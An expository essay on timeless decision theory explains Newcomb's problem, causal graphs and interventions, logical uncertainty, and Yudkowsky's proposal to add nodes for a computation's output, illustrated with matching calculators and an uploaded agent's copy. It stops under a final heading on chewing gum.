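# Timeless decision theory as a causal model with nodes for logical propositions

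## Newcomb's problem, causal graphs and interventions

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2009 and 2010 at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Decision theory is the study of which option an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most decision theorists broadly agree that the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about, which they can work out by drawing a graph of causes and effects. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010)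 keeps the graph and adds nodes that stand for mathematical facts, including the result of the agent's own deliberation.

### Newcomb's problem and the identical players

The two camps divided over a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Some time ago, a predictor forecast the agent's choice, put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing, and then went away. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which presents a successor to TDT, gives the predictor a record of 99% accuracy. The agent knows all this.

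| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, the agent who takes both boxes ends up $1,000 better off. Two-boxing therefore dominates, meaning that it does better whatever the state of the world. But people who one-box nearly always find the million, and people who two-box nearly always find an empty box. In the usual exchange, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, one-boxers point out that they fare better, and two-boxers answer that the predictor rewards irrationality and that each one-boxer gave up $1,000. Some two-boxers hold to this even for a predictor who never errs, since the contents of the box still do not depend causally on the choice. They can also grant that it would be wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box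 before the predictor makes the prediction, while maintaining that one-boxing itself is a mistake.

Newcomb's problem is relevant even though such predictors are rare, because the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has the same form without one. Two players who cannot communicate each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the payoffs below, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

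| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose the players are identical deterministic agents who know they are identical. Both will make the same move. Defection still dominates, because each player gains 1 by defecting whichever move the other makes. Yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 2 each. The philosophers Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis noticed that this is Newcomb's problem with the other player's move in place of the box.

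### Causal graphs

To state exactly where the two camps part, it helps to have a notation for causes, and the one that Yudkowsky adopts comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, with no route along the arrows that leads from a variable back to itself. An arrow runs from a "parent" to a variable whose value depends directly on it. In Yudkowsky's introductory example, the season influences both how likely it is to rain and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler influence whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement is apt to be slippery. As a set of equations:

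```
season    = f1(u1)
rain      = f2(season, u2)
sprinkler = f3(season, u3)
wet       = f4(rain, sprinkler, u4)
slippery  = f5(wet, u5)
```

These are structural equations. Like assignments in a computer program, they set the left side from the right side and never the reverse. Solving the fourth line for rain would be valid algebra, but the result would not be a structural equation, because wetting a pavement does not make it rain. The *u* terms stand for every influence the modeller has left out. They contain all the chance in the model, so once they have values, the rest can be calculated.

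Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that the assumptions of such a model lie in its missing arrows. An arrow means only that one variable may influence another, perhaps weakly, whereas the lack of an arrow from season to wetness means that the season makes pavements wet only through rain or sprinklers. Such assumptions make the probabilities manageable, because each variable needs only a probability given its parents. In Yudkowsky's example, the probability that it is summer is 25%, that a summer day is dry 80%, that the sprinkler is on in summer 30%, that the pavement is wet when the sprinkler is on and there is no rain 99%, and that a wet pavement is slippery 80%. The probability that all of these hold together is the product, about 4.8%.

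The missing arrows also imply that some facts become irrelevant once others are known. Someone who knows whether it has rained and whether the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the wetness of the pavement from the season. Rain and sprinkler together "screen off" wetness from the season. In general, C screens off A from B when A and B are independent once C is known, that is, when P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C). A common cause often screens off its effects from each other. On this graph, for example, rain and sprinkler are correlated over the year as a whole but independent within a single season.

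### The Markov condition and the sealed envelope

All of this assumes the Markov condition, which requires the *u* terms, the unknown influences on different variables, to be independent of each other. Each variable is then independent, given its parents, of everything not downstream of it. If the *u* terms are not independent, the graph yields false probabilities, and Yudkowsky gives a good example of how easily that happens.

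Somebody rolls a die, writes the number on two slips of paper, seals each in an envelope, and sends one to Outer Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place someone rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. These two rolls are timed so that not even light could travel from one to the other. A modeller who thinks about each place separately might draw an arrow from the Mongolian die to the Mongolian sum and another from the Neptunian die to the Neptunian sum, leaving the number in each envelope among the unknowns. No path connects the two halves of this graph, so it implies that the sums are independent. A sum of 10 in Mongolia and a sum of 4 on Neptune each have probability 1/12, so the graph gives the pair a probability of 1/144. The true probability is zero, because a sum of 10 requires at least a 4 in the envelope, which makes the sum on Neptune at least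 5.

The mistake was to treat one number as two independent unknowns. The graph needs a node for the number in the envelope, with an arrow to each sum. An arrow between the sums would not fix the mistake, since neither sum can influence the other. The remaining unknowns, the two local dice, are independent. The new node therefore screens off the sums from each other, which means that anyone who has seen the number in the envelope learns nothing about the sum on Neptune from the sum in Mongolia. A variable that affects others but is not directly observed, like this one, is called a latent node. Yudkowsky draws the general lesson that a correlation needs an explanation. If two coins in distant places came up the same a thousand times in a row, people would not settle for "that's just a correlation" but would look for whatever connects them.

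Adding nodes for latent variables can fail to restore the Markov property. Pearl holds that the property returns once these variables appear explicitly, a remark that *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) quotes. That paper builds the Markov condition into its definition of a causal model, but does not assume that adding further realistic variables can always satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) mentions that measurements on certain pairs of quantum particles are perfectly anti-correlated, although no local common cause screens them off from each other. The condition can also fail if a node is too coarse. For example, a node for whether the number in the envelope was high or low would leave some dependence between the sums, because the exact number would still affect both.

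The encyclopedia's list also contains a case with the same arithmetic as the envelope. If X, Y and Z are unrelated quantities, the variables X + Y and Y + Z depend on each other though neither causes the other. The encyclopedia attributes this to the variables not being properly distinct, since they overlap in Y. One can describe the envelope as either a common cause or a shared component. The choice makes no difference to predicting the sums, because the graph is correct once Y has a node.

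### Seeing and doing

A causal graph summarises correlations, and it also lets us calculate what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x. To calculate its effects, we replace the equation for X with X = x and leave the other equations unchanged. On the graph, this means cutting the arrows into X and recomputing only the variables downstream of it.

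Suppose someone pours a bucket of water over the pavement. This intervention replaces the equation for wetness with "wet = yes". Slipperiness changes as a result, but the probabilities for the season, the rain and the sprinkler stay the same. Seeing a wet pavement, by contrast, is evidence of rain and so, depending on the local climate, of the time of year. P(rain | wet) is therefore higher than P(rain), while P(rain | do(wet)) equals P(rain).

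Conditioning on an act and intervening on it can lead to opposite advice. Yudkowsky imagines a gene whose carriers like chewing gum and tend to die of throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives slight protection. Of carriers, 89% die if they chew and 99% if they do not; of everyone else, 8% and 11%. We also assume that half the population carries the gene, half chews gum, and carriers make up 90% of the chewers and 10% of the abstainers. Then roughly 81% of chewers die and 20% of abstainers, so gum looks lethal. To find the effect of chewing, we cut the arrow from the gene to the habit and keep the chance of carrying the gene at one half. The risk is then 48.5% with gum and 55% without. Both sets of figures are correct, but the first compares people who happen to chew with people who don't, while the second measures the effect of chewing. A person deciding whether to chew gum would seem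 to need the second set.

### The evidential and causal formulas

With this notation the two decision theories differ by a single symbol. Write u(x) for the value of outcome x and sum over all outcomes. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act *a* with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ u(x) · P(x | a),

and an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) picks the one with the highest value of

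EU(a) = Σ u(x) · P(x | do(a)).

Assuming that the agent values outcomes in Newcomb's problem by their dollar amounts and that the predictor is 99% accurate, the evidential sums are as follows. Given that the agent takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so the sum is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that the agent takes both, the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, so the sum is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent following EDT therefore takes one box. The sums are equal at an accuracy of 50.05%, so a predictor only slightly better than chance would be enough for this result. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent already certain of taking one box cannot calculate the second sum, because a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined.

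The causal sum requires a graph in which the agent's earlier frame of mind has one arrow to the forecast and another to the act. The forecast has an arrow to the box, and the box and act together determine the payoff. The intervention do(one box) cuts the arrow from frame of mind to act and leaves everything upstream unchanged. Let *p* be the chance that the box is full. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which simplifies to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, and will nearly always have left the box empty for an agent who relies on it.

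The gum case counts against EDT. An agent who follows the evidential formula literally will give up gum, and lose some real protection, because chewing would be evidence of having the gene. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which uses screening off. An agent who notices a craving for gum already has that evidence, and given the craving, chewing provides no further evidence about the gene, so the agent may as well chew. The philosopher Ellery Eells extended the defence to agents who cannot observe their own motives so clearly, by letting them treat a tentative decision as evidence and then reconsider. He also concluded that an evidential agent who reasons this way takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

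Neither formula as it stands gives both of the answers many people want, chewing the gum and taking one box. The graphs suggest that this is because, in each problem, something in the past affects both the act and a state of the world the agent cares about. EDT treats the act as evidence about that state in both problems, and CDT cuts the link in both. Gibbard and Harper said that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a close relative of the gum case. Yudkowsky disagrees, arguing that causal agents would bind themselves to one-boxing if they could do so before the predictor makes the forecast, since that would cause the predictor to fill the box. They would have no reason to bind themselves to give up gum, because no resolution can affect which genes they have. This argument leaves open what a causal agent should do after the forecast is made, but it does count against treating the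 two problems as the same.

The same difficulty is starker with the identical players. In Soares and Fallenstein's causal graph, each player's act is a separate node with an arrow to the payoff and no arrow to the other act. Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates. An intervention on one's own act does not change *p*, so cooperating is worth 2*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. A player who follows CDT therefore defects, the other player does too, and each gets 1. The evidential expected values are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

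Many decision theorists, including Lewis and James Joyce, accept the causal verdict that a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. Soares and Fallenstein object that this comparison relies on outcomes that cannot occur. If the players are identical deterministic agents, neither will ever defect alone and get 3 or cooperate alone and get 0, yet the causal calculation uses both payoffs. Treating the players like the confederates with their envelopes, and adding a latent node for the program they share, does not solve the problem. The graph would then correctly predict that the two acts are correlated, but the intervention would still be on the act, so it would cut the arrow from the new node along with any others leading into the act.

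### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

The unknowns so far have been physical, such as dice, genes and the contents of boxes. People can also be unsure of a mathematical fact that already follows from what they know, and this is called logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky's example is the product 678 × 987. Someone who has not done the multiplication, but has heard from a reliable source that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, might reasonably give each a probability of 50%. Few people mind assigning a probability of 1/6 to the number in the sealed envelope, even though it was fixed once somebody wrote it down. The same reply can be made to a statistician who objects that the product is a fixed number and has no probability. Yudkowsky's other reply is to force a choice between two gambles. In one, you are shot if the product is 669,186; in the other, you are shot unless a fair coin lands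 heads four times in a row. Taking the first seems sensible, and anyone who does so is treating the probability that the product is 669,186 as less than 15/16. Enough choices of this sort would show that the implied probability is close to one half. An ideal reasoner who saw every consequence of its beliefs at once would have no such uncertainty, but real agents have limited time to calculate and have to act anyway. Looking inside the envelope would settle the number on the slip, but settling the product requires a person or device to do the multiplication.

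## The output of a computation as a hidden common cause

Yudkowsky adds two things to causal graphs. The first concerns belief and does not yet involve choice. He holds that anyone who is unsure of a calculation's result, and who knows that more than one device will perform the calculation, needs a node in the graph for the result. His example is a pair of calculators.

### Two calculators with nothing left to inspect

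As with the envelopes, one calculator is in Outer Mongolia and the other is on Neptune. Each is about to multiply 678 by 987 and display the product, and no signal can pass between them before they do. A modeller has inspected both machines completely and knows that they work and which keys were pressed. But the modeller has not done the multiplication, and still gives the two candidate answers, 669,186 and 669,168, a probability of 1/2 each.

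Write M and N for the two displays, and s_M and s_N for the physical states of the two calculators before they start. In an ordinary causal graph the only arrow into each display comes from the state of its own calculator. The modeller knows both states, so the Markov condition makes the displays independent:

P(M, N | s_M, s_N) = P(M | s_M) × P(N | s_N).

Each factor is 1/2, whichever numbers we fill in. Each of the four combinations of displays therefore has probability 1/4, and the probability that the displays differ is 1/2.

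Nobody believes this, and Yudkowsky uses bets to show it. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $10 if the displays differ. The ticket is worth $5 on the unconnected graph, but a sensible person would turn it down. The same person would also turn down a ticket that costs 10 cents and pays $100 if the displays differ, which implies that they think the probability of a mismatch is less than 1 in 1,000. But they would expect a nearly certain profit of 10 cents from a ticket that costs $2 and pays $2.10 if the displays agree, even though it is worth only $1.05 on the unconnected graph.

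| Mongolia | Neptune | Unconnected graph | What people believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669,186 | 669,186 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 669,186 | 669,168 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 669,168 | 669,186 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 669,168 | 669,168 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Both distributions give each display, taken alone, an even chance of being 669,186. They disagree only about how the displays go together.

The state of a working calculator determines what it will display, so the uncertainty in the unconnected graph cannot come from a hidden random event. If we write M = f(s_M, u), the *u* term must represent the modeller's ignorance of what the known state leads to. The graph gives each display its own *u* and treats the two as independent, although both represent the same ignorance.

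*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2009 post, gives an earlier and shorter version of the argument, in which calculators on Mars and Venus both compute 123 × 456. Someone who hears that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088 will immediately conclude that the one on Venus does too, before light could have travelled between them. In the envelope example, this sort of inference was easy to explain because the graph omitted a physical slip of paper. Here the modeller has already looked at everything physical that could affect the displays.

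### Why the factory cannot explain the match

One could reply that the calculators have a common physical cause, perhaps a factory that built both. We could add a node F for the factory, with an arrow to the state of each calculator, to try to explain the match.

Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, works through why this fails. Start with the probability of everything except F, and sum over the possible conditions of the factory:

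P(M, N, s_M, s_N) = Σ P(F) · P(s_M | F) · P(s_N | F) · P(M | s_M) · P(N | s_N).

The last two factors do not depend on F, so they can move outside the sum. The remaining sum is P(s_M, s_N), and dividing both sides by it gives the original equation, P(M, N | s_M, s_N) = P(M | s_M) × P(N | s_N). The factory can influence the displays only through the states of the calculators, which the modeller has already seen. The same derivation works for any physical common cause that acts only through the states, so a more detailed history of the factory would not help.

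Altair also removes the factory from the example. Mayan engineers build a multiplying machine from cords and pegs, while cartographers in Song Dynasty China automate the abacus, and both groups enter 758,439 × 990,452. The two civilisations have had no contact for thousands of years. Yet if the third digit on the Chinese machine is odd, the third digit on the Mayan machine is effectively certain to be odd too. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example with calculators on different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens have discovered arithmetic separately.

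Suppose the modeller knows that the product is 669,186 but has not inspected the calculators, and the factory sometimes produces bad batches. A wrong number in Mongolia would then be a reason to expect a wrong number on Neptune, and the factory node F is the right one to represent that connection. A modeller who knows neither the product nor the state of the calculators needs both nodes, because inspecting the calculators would remove only the dependence through the factory, and doing the multiplication would remove only the dependence through the product.

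### The added node

Yudkowsky's remedy is to give the unknown product a node of its own. Call it O. The structural equations become

```
O = the result of 678 × 987   (669,186 or 669,168, probability 1/2 each)
M = f(s_M, O)
N = f(s_N, O)
```

Here *f* returns O if the state is that of a working calculator set to multiply 678 by 987. If somebody had set the calculator on Neptune to add 2 and 2, its display would not depend on O at all. The joint distribution is now

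P(M, N | s_M, s_N) = Σ P(O) · P(M | s_M, O) · P(N | s_N, O),

where the sum runs over the two candidates for O. Each candidate contributes 1/2 to the case in which both displays show it and nothing to any other case, which gives the right-hand column of the table. The Markov condition holds again, because O screens off the displays from each other.

Simpler repairs do not work as well. Merging the displays into one variable would guarantee that they match, but they are separate objects and could differ if, as Altair points out, one of the machines had a faulty carry mechanism. An arrow from M to N would give the right probabilities but misrepresent the effects of tampering. If someone in Mongolia opens the calculator and forces its display to read 669,168, the display on Neptune will not be affected. A model with O as the parent of both correctly predicts that an intervention on M does not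 change N.

O is a latent node, and every observation that bears on it is an observation of some device or person that has done the calculation. Suppose the modeller has a third calculator at hand, an old one that shows the right candidate nine times out of ten and the wrong one otherwise. It shows 669,186. By Bayes' theorem the probability that O is 669,186 rises from 1/2 to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

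The probability that the calculator in Mongolia will display 669,186 also becomes 0.9, as does the probability for the one on Neptune, while the probability that the two displays differ stays at zero. On the unconnected graph, the old calculator would be no evidence about either display, yet people rely on this kind of evidence when they check a sum on a spare calculator.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a similar case in which all the calculators are slightly unreliable. Two of them show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, and most people would conclude that 56,088 is the answer and the third calculator is wrong. They infer the product from the displays, then use it to predict what any unfinished calculator will show. If we give three calculators the same 90% reliability as the old one above, and two show 669,186 while the third shows 669,168, the likelihoods are 0.9 × 0.9 ×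 0.1 = 0.081 for the majority answer and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 for the other, so the majority answer again has a probability of 0.9. A modeller would treat three imperfect thermometers in the same room the same way. The post takes this resemblance as a reason to think that uncertainty about a product behaves like an ordinary causal node.

### Computations and algorithms

Yudkowsky uses the word "computation" to mean a calculation with every input filled in. Long multiplication is an algorithm, and it has no definite output until someone supplies two numbers. Multiplying 678 by 987 is a computation and has exactly one output. Only a computation can have a node of the kind described here, because an algorithm without its inputs has no definite result to be unsure of.

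Two machines can run the same algorithm without sharing a node. If the calculator on Neptune were set to compute 678 × 988, it would follow the same procedure as the one in Mongolia, but its display would depend on a different mathematical fact.

In the reverse case, Altair gives an abacus and a machine of cords and pegs a common parent because both arrive at the product, though they go through different steps. This is reasonable, but it requires the modeller to know that both procedures multiply correctly, which is itself a piece of mathematics. With two identical calculators in the same state, the modeller can see that the outputs must match without knowing what the devices calculate.

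### Whether the node is a thing

The graph describes a state of uncertainty, and it includes a node with arrows to Mongolia and Neptune because that uncertainty doesn't factor properly without it. Yudkowsky denies that using the graph requires Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of minds and matter. The node can still look like an abstract number that sets physical transistors, and *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* adds to that impression by calling it "Platonic", though in quotation marks. Altair defines a logical node as representing the uncertainty that whoever draws the network has about a particular logical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares stay agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations and say that they posit a logical object only to simplify the exposition.

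The calculator example supports the modest reading. Someone who traced the currents through the Mongolian calculator step by step could predict its display from physics alone, without mentioning products. The node is for people who haven't done that. A shortcut is to notice that the product must end in 6, since 8 × 7 = 56, so it is 669,186. A modeller who notices this gives O a probability of 1. The displays are then independent in the formal sense, because nothing is left to learn about either of them, although nothing has changed in Mongolia or on Neptune.

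A reasoner with unlimited time and computing power who knew everything except the contents of the sealed envelopes would still need a node for the number on the slips, but not for 678 × 987, which it could calculate. This makes it hard to regard the logical node as another part of the world, but a reasoner with limited time still needs it.

### Probabilities for a settled fact

Yudkowsky adds a Dutch book argument to the forced choice between gambles. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the product is 669,186, and the same for a ticket on 669,168. The two tickets cost $1.20 and return at most $1. To avoid a sure loss, a person who must bet on the product has to use betting rates that add up to 1, just as with a coin.

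This argument does not meet a technical objection. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain that standard probability theory leaves no room for this kind of uncertainty. Under that theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Because 678 × 987 = 669,186 is a truth of arithmetic, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so it must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) makes the same point about computations, noting that a fully coherent distribution gives every theorem a probability of 1. Such a distribution represents what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever, so it cannot represent doubt about a computation's output.

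The modeller is also open to a Dutch book. A modeller who assigns probability 1/2 to 669,168 being the product will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is. Anyone who has done the multiplication and found a different answer can sell that ticket at no risk. By the usual standard, the modeller is irrational for not already knowing the answer.

Yudkowsky accepts that the probabilities range over what he calls "impossible possible worlds". A world in which 678 × 987 is 669,168 is impossible, but it is possible as far as the modeller can tell. This describes a limited reasoner's situation accurately enough. It also means that a graph with a logical node does not represent a textbook probability distribution over logically possible worlds, and that another account is needed of which probabilities over impossible worlds are good.

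### Where the probabilities come from

*Timeless Decision Theory* gives no rule for setting the prior over O. At most, it suggests asking a human mathematician. Altair likewise leaves the priors to "some other reasoning process", presumably the one that produced the causal graph, and lists the question as an open problem.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why it is hard to find a rule for assigning probabilities to logical propositions. No computable method can assign probabilities that are consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, because such a theory has more consequences than any reasoner can work out. Immunity to bad bets, at least in its usual form, therefore can't be the standard for good mathematical reasoning, and it is unclear what should replace it.

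Researchers have since made some progress. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) presents an algorithm for sequences of mathematical statements whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. The probabilities it assigns to the statements converge on the coin's bias. *Logical Induction* goes further with an algorithm that treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and adjusts prices as a slow deductive process proves theorems. The old standard required that no set of bets could exploit the reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks a finite amount can earn unlimited profits from the prices. A reasoner who meets this weaker standard can lose 50 cents on 678 × 987 without being irrational. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, such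 a reasoner will eventually assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7.

This shows that probabilities for mathematical facts can meet a principled standard, which was in doubt when Yudkowsky wrote. But it does not supply the prior for the two calculators. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and its guarantees hold only in the long run or in the limit, so they do not determine what anyone should believe about a particular product at a particular time.

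The model needs the node as long as the modeller has any doubt about the product, however that doubt ought to be measured. Let *q* be the modeller's probability that the product is 669,186. The unconnected graph gives a mismatch a probability of 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 18% even when *q* is 0.9, whereas the graph with the node gives a probability of zero for every *q*.

There is also no general method for deciding which logical nodes a graph should contain. Altair says such a method would find every node that results from a calculation, group those that result from the same calculation, and give each group one new parent. Anybody can do this by eye for two calculators given the same problem. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists harder cases that it leaves unsolved, such as computations that depend on other computations or that reason about them without simulating them. Arbital's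 *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft from an online reference site, expresses doubt that this kind of graph can represent anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places.

In that simple case, two outcomes are logically correlated for a given reasoner if they remain dependent even when the reasoner knows their physical starting states in full, because the same unknown mathematical fact determines both. This definition excludes an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. Anyone who has inspected both knows their colours, so no dependence remains for a logical node to explain. But if both are about to compute 678 × 987, a reasoner who has inspected them but has not done the multiplication is unsure what each will display, yet certain that the displays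 will match.

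## Choosing by intervening on one's own computation

So far the logical node has only been used to predict what two calculators will display. Yudkowsky's second addition turns the model into a theory of choice. An agent includes in its causal graph a node for the output of its own decision computation, and compares its options by intervening on that node instead of on its physical act.

### Why the agent's decision needs a node

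In an ordinary causal graph, an intervention comes from outside. If someone pours water over the pavement, for example, the graph has no node for why they did it. This works only if their reasons are independent of the other influences in the graph, and Yudkowsky points out that the reasons behind human decisions often aren't. An experimenter who wants to confirm that wetting a pavement doesn't affect rain might wait for a shower to stop before fetching the bucket, so pouring would correlate with dry weather in the records. Medical researchers avoid this problem by tossing coins to assign patients to treatments.

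Decisions have causes, and an agent may face problems that it can handle only by including those causes in its causal graph. The graph for Newcomb's problem includes the agent's earlier frame of mind. But if the same decision computation runs in two places, a physical cause is not enough to explain why the outputs match, just as the factory was not enough to explain the matching calculators. Someone could inspect an agent and its perfect copy in full detail, have no idea what either will choose, and still be sure that they will choose alike. The graph therefore needs a node for the output that both will reach.

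### The decision rule

TDT tells the agent to choose the output that has the best expected outcome when it intervenes on this node. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the rule as a formula. In the notation used earlier, the agent picks the *a* with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ u(x) · P(this computation yields a □→ x | rest of the universe).

The arrow with a box stands for the counterfactual "if this computation yielded *a*, then *x* would follow." The agent evaluates it by surgery on its causal graph. A CDT agent does the same, but with do(act = *a*) instead of the TDT agent's do(output of this computation = *a*).

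"This computation" is the calculation the agent performs when it evaluates the formula, which can look circular. To work out what would follow from taking one box, the agent needs to know what its copies will do, but they will do whatever this calculation outputs, and it hasn't finished yet. If the agent ran the calculation again inside itself to get the answer, that inner calculation would need another inside it, and so on forever. The agent avoids this regress by intervening on the output. For each option *a*, it assumes that the output is *a*, works out what follows and records the value. It returns one of the options as its actual output only after comparing them all.

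To pick out the right node in its graph, the agent needs an accurate description of its own computation, but it does not need to know the node's value in advance. The post invokes a "Gödelian diagonal" for this self-reference, after the logician Kurt Gödel's technique for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows how to write a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

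Intervening also prevents a faulty inference about what an action is worth. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, discusses an example from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. An agent can choose among several numbered actions, each worth its own number. After working out that action 7 is worth 7, the agent considers action 6. It reasons that, since it always picks the most valuable action, action 6 would have to be worth at least 7 if it picked it, but action 6 is worth 6. An agent that intervenes on its output cuts the output off from the considerations that produce it, so it can suppose that it picks action 6 without concluding anything about what action 6 is worth.

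*Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) never states the full algorithm. Yudkowsky describes the procedure in words and postpones the formal version in order to add steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, which requires that a choice still look best to an agent who has decided on it. The paper then discusses free will and determinism and ends without returning to the algorithm. It includes formulas for evidential and causal decision theory, but not for timeless decision theory. Readers therefore have to rely on the formula from the 2009 posts and cannot tell what the extra steps would have changed.

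The wording also differs, since the paper has the agent compute expected utility "conditional upon" its output, while the posts specify surgery. The two methods agree in the examples below, because the logical node has no parents in their graphs, and conditioning on a node without parents gives the same probabilities as intervening on it. It would matter in a graph that also had nodes for the reasons behind the output, as Drescher's example shows.

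### Andy and his copy

To make Newcomb's predictor less mysterious, Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Andy, a human mind that runs on a computer and that other people can copy exactly. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings. They run the copy, play it a recording which announces that the opaque box is already either full or empty, and see what it chooses. If the copy takes one box, they put the million in the opaque box. Andy hears the same recording and makes his own choice at 8 a.m. As equations:

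```
output = what Andy's decision computation returns
copy   = f(state at 7 a.m., output)
Andy   = f(state at 7 a.m., output)
box    = full if copy takes one box, otherwise empty
payoff = g(Andy, box)
```

As with the calculators, *f* passes on the output if the state belongs to a mind running the computation. Andy evaluates his two options by setting the output to each in turn and recomputing everything downstream.

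| | Output set to "one box" | Output set to "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Andy's state at 7 a.m. | unchanged | unchanged |
| Copy's choice | one box | both boxes |
| Opaque box | full | empty |
| Andy's choice at 8 a.m. | one box | both boxes |
| Andy's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Andy takes one box. The experimenters' rule for filling the box and the $1,000 in the transparent box also stay the same in both columns. If Andy had followed CDT, he would have intervened on the line for his choice at 8 a.m. The copy's choice and the box's contents are not downstream of that line, so they would have stayed the same too, and he would have taken both boxes.

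This calculation doesn't require a signal to travel back to 7 a.m., and the box does not go from empty to full while Andy thinks. Yudkowsky proposes saying that decisions determine outcomes rather than change them. The output of Andy's computation was fixed all along, but Andy has to do the computation to find out what it is.

A person can accept this graph and still reject TDT. An onlooker who thinks Andy is 60% likely to take one box should also think the box is 60% likely to be full, and the graph gives this result whichever decision theory the onlooker prefers. Yudkowsky stresses that using such a graph to form beliefs does not commit anyone to intervening on its logical node.

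The predictor need not run an exact copy of Andy's reasoning. In a well-known story, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss was told as a schoolboy to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and found the answer, 5,050, without adding them one by one. If a predictor has a similar shortcut that provably gives the same answer as Andy's reasoning, one node can still represent both. It is much harder to say what the graph should look like if the shortcut is only likely to give the same answer.

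### Identical players

The Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents works the same way. A player who follows TDT draws one node for the output of the computation that both players run, with an arrow to each player's move. Setting the output to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, which is worth 2. Setting it to "defect" makes both defect, which is worth 1, so the player cooperates. The calculation leaves out the payoffs of 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone because no output of the shared computation leads to them.

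The player cooperates out of self-interest alone. Yudkowsky regards this as a formal version of what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called "superrationality". Whether the player cooperates depends on the opponent. If the opponent runs an unrelated computation and will cooperate with probability *p*, setting one's own output leaves *p* unchanged. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, as in the causal calculation, so an agent following TDT defects.

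A comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a game in which this disposition to cooperate is a disadvantage. You submit a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against TDT programs. Each TDT program is given your program's code and has an even chance of playing either your program or another TDT program. Each player gets 5 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If you submit a CDT program, the TDT programs can predict from its code that it will defect. Each calculates that cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.5 (half of 5 plus half of 0), while defecting would lead to mutual defection against either opponent and a payoff of only 1. They therefore cooperate, and your program gets 6. If you submit a TDT program, everyone cooperates and it gets 5.

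So even someone who follows TDT would do better to submit a program that doesn't. Yudkowsky replied that the case lies outside the class of problems TDT was designed for, since the other programs respond to how your program decides as well as to what it decides. That reading is fair, but it considerably narrows the claim that agents following TDT do better.

### Chewing gum and the gating variable

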